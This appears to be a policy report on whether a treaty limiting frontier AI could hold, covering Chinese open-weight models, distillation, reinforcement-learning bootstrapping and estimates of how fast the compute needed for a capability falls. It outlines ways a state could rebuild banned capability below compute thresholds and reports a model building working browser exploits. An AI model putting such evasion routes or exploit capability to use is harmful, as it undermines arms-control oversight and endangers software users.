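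Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Kimi K3 scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. The model doesn't depend on American chips. According to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Alibaba and a computing platform using Huawei chips had adapted their systems to run it by the day after its release. An agreement that tracked only Nvidia's chips would therefore miss some of the hardware that can run the model.

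GLM-5.3 is notable for its hacking ability. Z.ai announced it in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch. They were public by September. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

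DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes much less computation to run because it uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion weights for each token, although all of them have to be in memory. DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think it is probably far more efficient for those models than the public alternatives. Better serving software also raises the minimum capability a state would have under limits, because the state can run more copies of the same model on a fixed number of chips.

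Smaller models fit on hardware that nobody could realistically monitor. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on a single top gaming graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on a difficult science test in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

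More recent evidence on gaming cards is thin. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that a card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. That would be about 18 months after GLM-5.2 appeared and roughly two years behind the closed frontier, a much longer lag than Epoch AI measured. Osman calls the prediction conservative. Even if he is right, the longer lag would matter more for controlling individuals than for controlling states, which can afford larger machines.

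### What the files leave out

Publication spreads methods as well as models. Google published the design of the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite this as one of several examples of "leaky" AI knowledge. They think even a secretive release can help competitors. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach could work, which showed other laboratories where to focus.

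They contrast this with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have kept their advantage for decades. Those technologies depend on factories, large investments and tacit manufacturing skill. Frontier AI depends on some of these too, so a state that downloads an open model gets a working copy of something close to the frontier but not the means to build the next one.

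Computing power is the clearest example. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and by 14 months at most. The shortage of chips is one likely reason for the lag.

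Developers also keep much of their method private. Krywko quotes the Stanford computer scientist James Landay, who distinguishes "open weight" from "open source". A company can publish weights without saying what data it used or how it trained the model. Z.ai, for instance, did not disclose the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

Some developers share much more. Nvidia publishes most of the data for its Nemotron models. Xiaomi released a detailed report on MiMo-V2.6-Pro and some of the reinforcement-learning environments used to train it, which Brand and Lambert call rare at this scale. A state that had lost its own environments could use Xiaomi's, although they are only a small part of what a frontier laboratory has. Outsiders still need skilled people of their own to reproduce unpublished methods.

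### The case for openness

AISI points out that users can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them without worrying that a company will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper to use. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. People's Daily, the newspaper of China's ruling party, argues that open models give developing countries frontier capabilities at low cost. The argument is good publicity for China, but these prices support it.

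Supporters of open model weights say that they help with security too. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since organizations with well-staffed security teams would gain the most and hospitals the least.

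Open models might even make deep restraint easier to accept, because people who lost access to frontier AI would still have good models for most purposes. A published model also gives the same fallback to everyone who has the chips to run it, whereas a hidden closed model gives its owner an advantage over a rival that obeyed the agreement. But countries and criminal groups that never signed would have that fallback too.

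### What governments were doing in late 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The list includes foundation models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when someone deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through an online interface. The list is still a draft, but advance registration for some transfers took effect on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

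The proposal has not ended open releases so far, though it could have, since publishing weights lets anyone deploy a model abroad. Within a week, an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Brand and Lambert found the alarm overblown because the proposal provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, and they say it may be aimed more at sales of Chinese AI companies to foreign buyers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month.

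The proposal still matters because it would give Beijing a procedure it could tighten later. Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights but has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, since China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

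The American debate is mostly about whether to let people use Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear whether this also affects models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, which include some of Nvidia's. The release of Kimi K3 had already started an argument in Silicon Valley about wider bans. Krywko quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American laboratories would be wrong to give up on open weights, because Chinese models could become the standard choice worldwide.

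The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly excludes open models, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does test them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, though still well behind the strongest closed American models.

None of these measures removes a model that is already public. A ban on Chinese models would stop law-abiding American companies from using them, but foreign governments and criminals would keep their copies. American chip controls may have encouraged open releases. Chan argues that companies short of chips gain more from publishing their weights, because other firms then run the models on their own hardware.

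### If releases stopped

The capability floor set by open-weight models rises only when somebody publishes a better model. If every developer stopped publishing, the floor would stay at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals, apart from improvements that users made themselves. One company's decision to stop would change little. Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in mid-2024, and Meta now offers a newer model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. But by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks by Cloutier and colleagues, and Chinese developers have raised the floor several times since.

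A decision by the Chinese government would matter far more. American companies would still publish models, but they would first have to surpass the Chinese models already in circulation. Reflection's Beam was the strongest American model under a permissive licence in October 2026, but it was not the best open model available.

Negotiators would gain more from a halt to releases the earlier it came. If releases stopped now and closed models kept improving by 14 points a year until an agreement began in two years, the floor would then be about 36 points below the frontier (the 8-point gap of early 2026 plus another 28), slightly more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. If releases continued until signing, the agreement could take away only about 8 points, or roughly half a year of progress.

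A halt to releases would not stop people from improving the models they already had. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Anyone with the published weights, good training tasks and enough chips could attempt something similar, so a state can make a published model somewhat more capable than it was at release.

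## Rebuilding from smaller permitted models

An agreement that bans frontier AI would probably still let the parties train small models, and they could download larger ones that others had published. A state might then use either of two easily confused methods to get better models. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, so it requires a working strong model or at least a stored collection of its answers. Bootstrapping uses a weaker model to help produce a stronger one. A state that has switched off its frontier models and deleted all their outputs can only bootstrap.

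### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In distillation, a student model learns to match the whole list of probabilities that a teacher model gives for the same passage. At each position in the text, training reduces the quantity

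L = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum runs over every possible token a, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token, and q(a) is the student's. L is smallest when the two lists are identical.

For example, ordinary training might teach a student model only that "Canberra" comes after "The capital of Australia is". A teacher model might assign a probability of 90 percent to "Canberra", 8 percent to "Sydney" and almost zero to "banana", so the student also learns that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "banana".

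Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so outsiders can only train on the text, treating each token the teacher generated as the right answer. Most people call this distillation, although Epoch AI considers the term inaccurate here.

Text from reasoning models is particularly useful because it includes the working. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights solved 3.4 percent of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. On harder competition problems the working helped much less, raising the score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. The Llama model had solved under 1 percent of the school problems before this training, which suggests that it couldn't present its answers properly,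 so part of the gain may be in format rather than skill.

### How much a student keeps

The best-documented public example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and trained six smaller public models on them. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and four of the smaller models solved in a maths competition (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

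| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so the largest student in the table needs about a twentieth of the memory. That student scored only 3 points below R1 on MATH and about 9 below it on GPQA. The smallest student still solved 84 percent of the MATH problems, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its GPQA score is less impressive because guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. A small model seems to hold methods for solving maths problems much better than a large stock of scientific facts. The sizes aren't perfectly comparable, because the 7-billion-weight student started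 from a model that already specialised in maths.

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens, which would take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Training the 32-billion-weight student on that much text takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in a little over half an hour at 40 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. However, the student must already be a competent model, and pre-training one of that size takes more than a thousand times as much compute.

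### What distillation saves

Distillation can also replace part of pre-training. Apertus, a public family of models, includes a 4-billion-weight student distilled from an 8-billion-weight teacher. According to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), training the student took 2.0 × 10²² operations, about a fifth of what Hugging Face used to pre-train the slightly smaller SmolLM3. But training the teacher took 3.7 × 10²³ operations, about 18 times as many, and a state that has destroyed its teacher would have to train both models.

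In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the teacher's error. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training. A developer who wants a single model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly.

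Researchers have found that a better teacher eventually produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. Distillation into a very small model therefore has a limit that more teacher outputs don't remove. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 0.78 on a measure of quality, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary model with 13 billion.

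Epoch AI thinks distillation lets a developer get close to a frontier model's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, and it calls the evidence patchy. Student models distilled from R1 seemed to save several-fold on compute when measured by GPQA and a hundredfold or more when measured by MATH, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time, though the small models do worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

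Cutting training compute by two-thirds would shorten a 72-day training run to 24 days on the same chips. This would matter to a state that could still use a strong model, perhaps because an ally had not signed the agreement.

### Climbing without a teacher

A state that bootstraps has no stronger model to copy, so it must get any new information from another source. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, that source is the grader. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way, starting from a base model it had not post-trained on reasoning examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

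*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the compute for reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute for pre-training. A thousand chips could do it in about four days. The method yields little information for the compute it uses, because each long answer is marked only right or wrong. If all 16 answers to a task are wrong, each score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from tasks it never solves.

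The state could also have the model attempt each problem many times, use a grader to reject the wrong answers, and train the model on the rest. DeepSeek used this method on an intermediate version of R1. Again, the only new information is which answers the grader accepts, and most of the compute goes to generating answers that it rejects.

Filtering works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one solution in 64 attempts, but the chance falls to 0.6 percent if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems on a single attempt and 90 percent when given 64 attempts, so filtering could raise its score on these problems by about ten points at most, unless the model also learned something more general. DeepSeek tried a more elaborate search, in which the model explored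 solutions piece by piece and learned from the results, but couldn't get repeated improvements from it.

In weak-to-strong training, a larger student model learns from the outputs of a smaller teacher model. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes made smaller errors than their teachers, plausibly because a larger student learns the teacher's consistent patterns more easily than its random mistakes. The teacher can pass on only what it has already learned, so anything further has to come from the student's own pre-training or from new text. The state would have to pay for training the large student and for running the teacher. There is also little reason to expect the gain to repeat indefinitely. In their formula, Busbridge and colleagues assume that a student with unlimited size and data ends up exactly as good as its teacher.

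Engineers can also enlarge an existing model by copying or widening its layers and then training it further. The added weights contain no new information until the model trains on more text. Starting from a working model saves some compute, but making full use of the larger size still takes a large training run, which a compute threshold forbids.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design makes it perform like models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

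### Where the gains level off

Reinforcement learning improves a model slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes this curve from experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most of the adjustments that developers recommend changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but made little difference to the ceiling. The early part of the curve was a good predictor of the result of a 100,000-chip-hour run. A state could therefore find out with fairly little compute whether reinforcement learning would make a permitted model as capable as the state needed.

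Small models seem to have limited room to improve. DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method began to work well at 32 billion weights. However, DeepSeek also got a maths-specialised model with 7 billion weights to 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for its standard version, so good preparation can partly make up for small size.

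Even at 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning alone did much worse than distillation from R1. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model solved 47.0 percent of AIME problems, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 solved 72.6 percent. The gap was smaller on GPQA, where they scored 55.0 and 62.1 percent. Pre-training a model of this size on as much text as Olmo 3 used takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest known run used more than 400 times as many. A threshold somewhat above 10²⁴ operations would therefore permit models that respond well to reinforcement learning.

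Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up with enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. But a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

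Later work has challenged this result. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites experiments in which longer reinforcement learning let models solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the earlier result to the lack of any signal from problems that the model always fails, and argues that a curriculum can overcome this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still treats the question as open. It attributes the gain in the model it examines to a few decisions that the base model would not have made.

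If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, a state with small models has to do a large pre-training run before it can get much further. If reinforcement learning with a good curriculum adds new abilities, the state could do more of the rebuilding on small models, with less compute and less risk of detection.

A curriculum has limits too, at least for very small models. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes models with 0.6 and 1.4 billion weights that learned to work out more and more steps ahead without writing them down. Their progress slowed as training continued, and a curve with a ceiling fitted that progress better than one without. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that starts with a small model and ends near the frontier. The frontier laboratories reached today's capabilities without a stronger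 teacher, so this can be done, but they used ever larger pre-training runs.

### What a small model inherits

A small permitted model might have been trained on the outputs of a banned one. It would be a better starting point than its training compute suggests, because it could already solve problems that an ordinary model of its size can't. DeepSeek trained small models on R1's outputs without reinforcement learning, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. A state could add reinforcement learning after breaking the agreement, or even under it if the rules covered only pre-training.

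The small model could also pass on what it had learned by writing worked solutions to train a larger new model, which would get its factual knowledge from ordinary text. Something similar may already happen between companies. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model. Each generation would probably lose something, especially factual knowledge, though further training could replace some of it.

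A compute threshold that counts only the student's own training would miss what the student gains from the teacher. Negotiators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, or prohibit permitted models from learning from banned ones. Either rule would be hard to check, because a few gigabytes of text are enough to teach a student, and many public datasets, including Olmo 3's, already contain answers from frontier models.

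### The accusations against Chinese developers

The United States accuses Chinese companies of depending on distillation. In April 2026, the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to The Next Web. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful a US China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that in July, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3's weights, which anyone can download, already contain some of Fable 5's abilities. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models at the same time.

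*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Distillation from American models seems to go well beyond one company. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai is more critical of the accusations, arguing that the dispute lets Washington turn its domestic policy agenda into diplomatic action.

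Anthropic accepts that distillation can be a legitimate way to train AI but objects to competitors using it to acquire capabilities cheaply, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert criticizes many claims about distillation and discusses other causes. The companies have more chips than they used to, fewer customers to serve, and small teams that concentrate on one model. They have also begun to buy more training data. A Moonshot engineer suggested that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier, and this would help a rebuilding state too.

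### The delays of November 2026

The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is an imperfect test of what happens when developers lose access to stronger models they can distill. On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai had missed its November target for the model, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought new American limits on computing could push the release into early 2027 or later.

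Those limits, which took effect on 19 November, require a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from American chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s and says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot, which rents chips abroad for training, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. Constantin calculates that this would move Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. That delay was a forecast, but GLM-5.5 was already late.

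The new chip rule probably did not cause Z.ai to miss its November target, since the rule was a week old and existing suppliers had three months to comply. Distillation is only one of the other possible explanations. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as the model behind GLM-5.4, so it needs far more computing, and older export controls had already made chips scarce. Large models also run late for ordinary technical reasons. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much each cause contributed to the delay.

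Better records might not be enough to separate the effects of the two restrictions, because each makes the other worse. CNAS points out that distillation produces training data on American companies' chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. A company that loses its teacher model has to do more reinforcement learning and more experiments itself, so it needs more computing just as the chip rule reduces the supply. Separating the effects would require a comparison with a similar company that had lost only its teacher model or only its chips.

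The safeguards only partly cut companies off from teacher models. Companies kept the answers they had already collected, and Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Under deep restraint, by contrast, every party would have switched off its strongest models.

Cornelißen relays an estimate closer to the treaty case. In October, researchers at DeepSeek reportedly thought that Chinese models' lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if companies could not distil at all. That guess implies that losing every strong teacher model would delay a good laboratory by about three to six months, though it comes from people who still had chips and experienced staff.

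## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Losing every teacher model would slow a rebuild, but better training methods could more than offset the delay. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, the same capability would need a twenty-seventh of the original compute at the low rate and less than a 200,000th at the high rate.

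### Measuring the fall

The simplest method starts with a capability, usually defined as a score on a set of tests. Researchers list the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. A line fitted to these points gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If the least compute needed was 10²⁵ operations one year and 2 × 10²⁴ the next, that factor is five.

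Researchers also express the same gain as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose new methods let a developer do with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶. The efficiency gain is tenfold, so the developer's effective compute is 10²⁶. This assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which is often untrue.

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that some model has already reached, so anyone with good records can measure it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because it requires knowing, for instance, what OpenAI could have achieved in 2023 by training GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the same methods, and nobody ran that experiment.

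Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. But if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, better methods may matter more there than for followers.

Rebuilding is a form of catch-up, so the relevant estimates are those of catch-up progress. However, these estimates come from years when developers who were behind could learn from stronger models that were still running.

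### From threefold to tenfold

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. An earlier study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months.

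This estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. A later calculation on updated data gave the same central figure but a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

A difficulty with longer records is that tests wear out. A test that separates today's models would have given both GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero, and one that separated those two is now too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that

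score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach.

They then related capability to training compute F by

C = k log F + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had only 12 suitable models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose. This gave about sixfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family.

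Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about k, the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute. If capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by g a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year. If the true k were three-quarters of the estimate, a sixfold yearly fall would become elevenfold. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler method, drawing lines through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute. The median result was about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. They put this analysis in an appendix because they thought it unreliable.

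Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho reviewed these and other estimates and guessed that progress was around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the earlier figures, this guess includes post-training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

One of Ho's papers, for example, assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho accepts that the criticism may be devastating. Another study, by Whitfill and two colleagues, estimated growth of 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

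Ho still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree on it. Ho also estimates a 2-fold to 5-fold yearly gain by comparing two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Tenfold a year is harder to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Better data probably explains part of this, as does the greater saving from some methods in larger runs.

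### Scher's estimate and its critics

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the study of verification mechanisms, thought the simple method deserved more trust. In December 2025 he applied it to models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He drew a separate trend line for each of several score thresholds. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a threshold was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was 57-fold a year.

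Scher's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher took account of earlier research as well as these results.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed its Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls around 40-fold a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers and so writes many more tokens.

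Some of the lines are based on very little data. The one for a score of 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year because it started with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less. Ho gives a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold fall if it continued at that rate for a year. Differences like these mostly show that one company was more efficient than another, not that the whole field improved that quickly.

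The line for a score of 20 is more informative for an agreement that lasts several years. It begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and runs for 28 months, with eight models that each set a new record for low compute. The compute needed to reach that score fell 8.6-fold a year, about half the median rate for all the thresholds.

In the public discussion, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had driven the result, because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method unreliable, since small choices led to such different answers.

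Scher and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic thought threefold was too low and 16-fold to 26-fold was reasonable as a measure of test scores. But the critic also thought the higher range overstated real catch-up progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do more reasoning. Scher accepted the first two points as limitations. Scher counted learning to reason as algorithmic progress, but acknowledged that longer answers might be substituting for training compute.

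### The forecast for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on the estimate. The critic thought arranging a bet would take too much time and proposed that they each publish a prediction instead. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Each predicted the least training compute needed to score 65 a year later.

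| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80 percent interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | about 13-fold |

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The critic's figure is therefore enough to train a model that uses 3 billion weights per token on 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp uses about twelve times as many weights per token.

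The date has passed, but neither forecaster seems to have published a result, and the index has changed too much to show who was right. According to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks when it introduced version 4.0. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page, which repeats the company's data, later listed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9, half its original score. Artificial Analysis moved the index further towards agentic tasks in June 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model had reached 65 on that version with any amount of compute.

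A fair test of the forecast would look for the model that needed the least compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whatever score that performance gets on the scale. The test could use Epoch AI's separate index, which gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 144. It would also need reliable compute figures for the small models of 2026. Until those are available, we can't judge whether the forecast was right.

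### Training the same small model faster

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know exactly how much compute each run took. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Contestants train a model with about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100s and try to reach a fixed error on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible. Every record comes with its code and logs.

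The records imply an efficiency gain of about 30-fold over the methods of 2019 in seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Running the chips more efficiently added only about 10 percent over the life of the competition, although the starting code was already well optimised.

The competition holds the data constant, so it leaves out one of the main sources of progress. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but the estimate relies on incomplete information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Byrnes's figures for nanochat imply a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year, even though they include the gains from cheaper hardware.

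The low figure, 1.6-fold, could be too high or too low. Contestants find tricks that work only for this model and this test, and the competition's founder expects some of them to fail at larger sizes, which would make the figure too high. But a tiny model can't benefit much from methods that help mainly in large runs, and the competition doesn't include post-training. For a frontier model, 1.6-fold is probably closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

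### Falling prices

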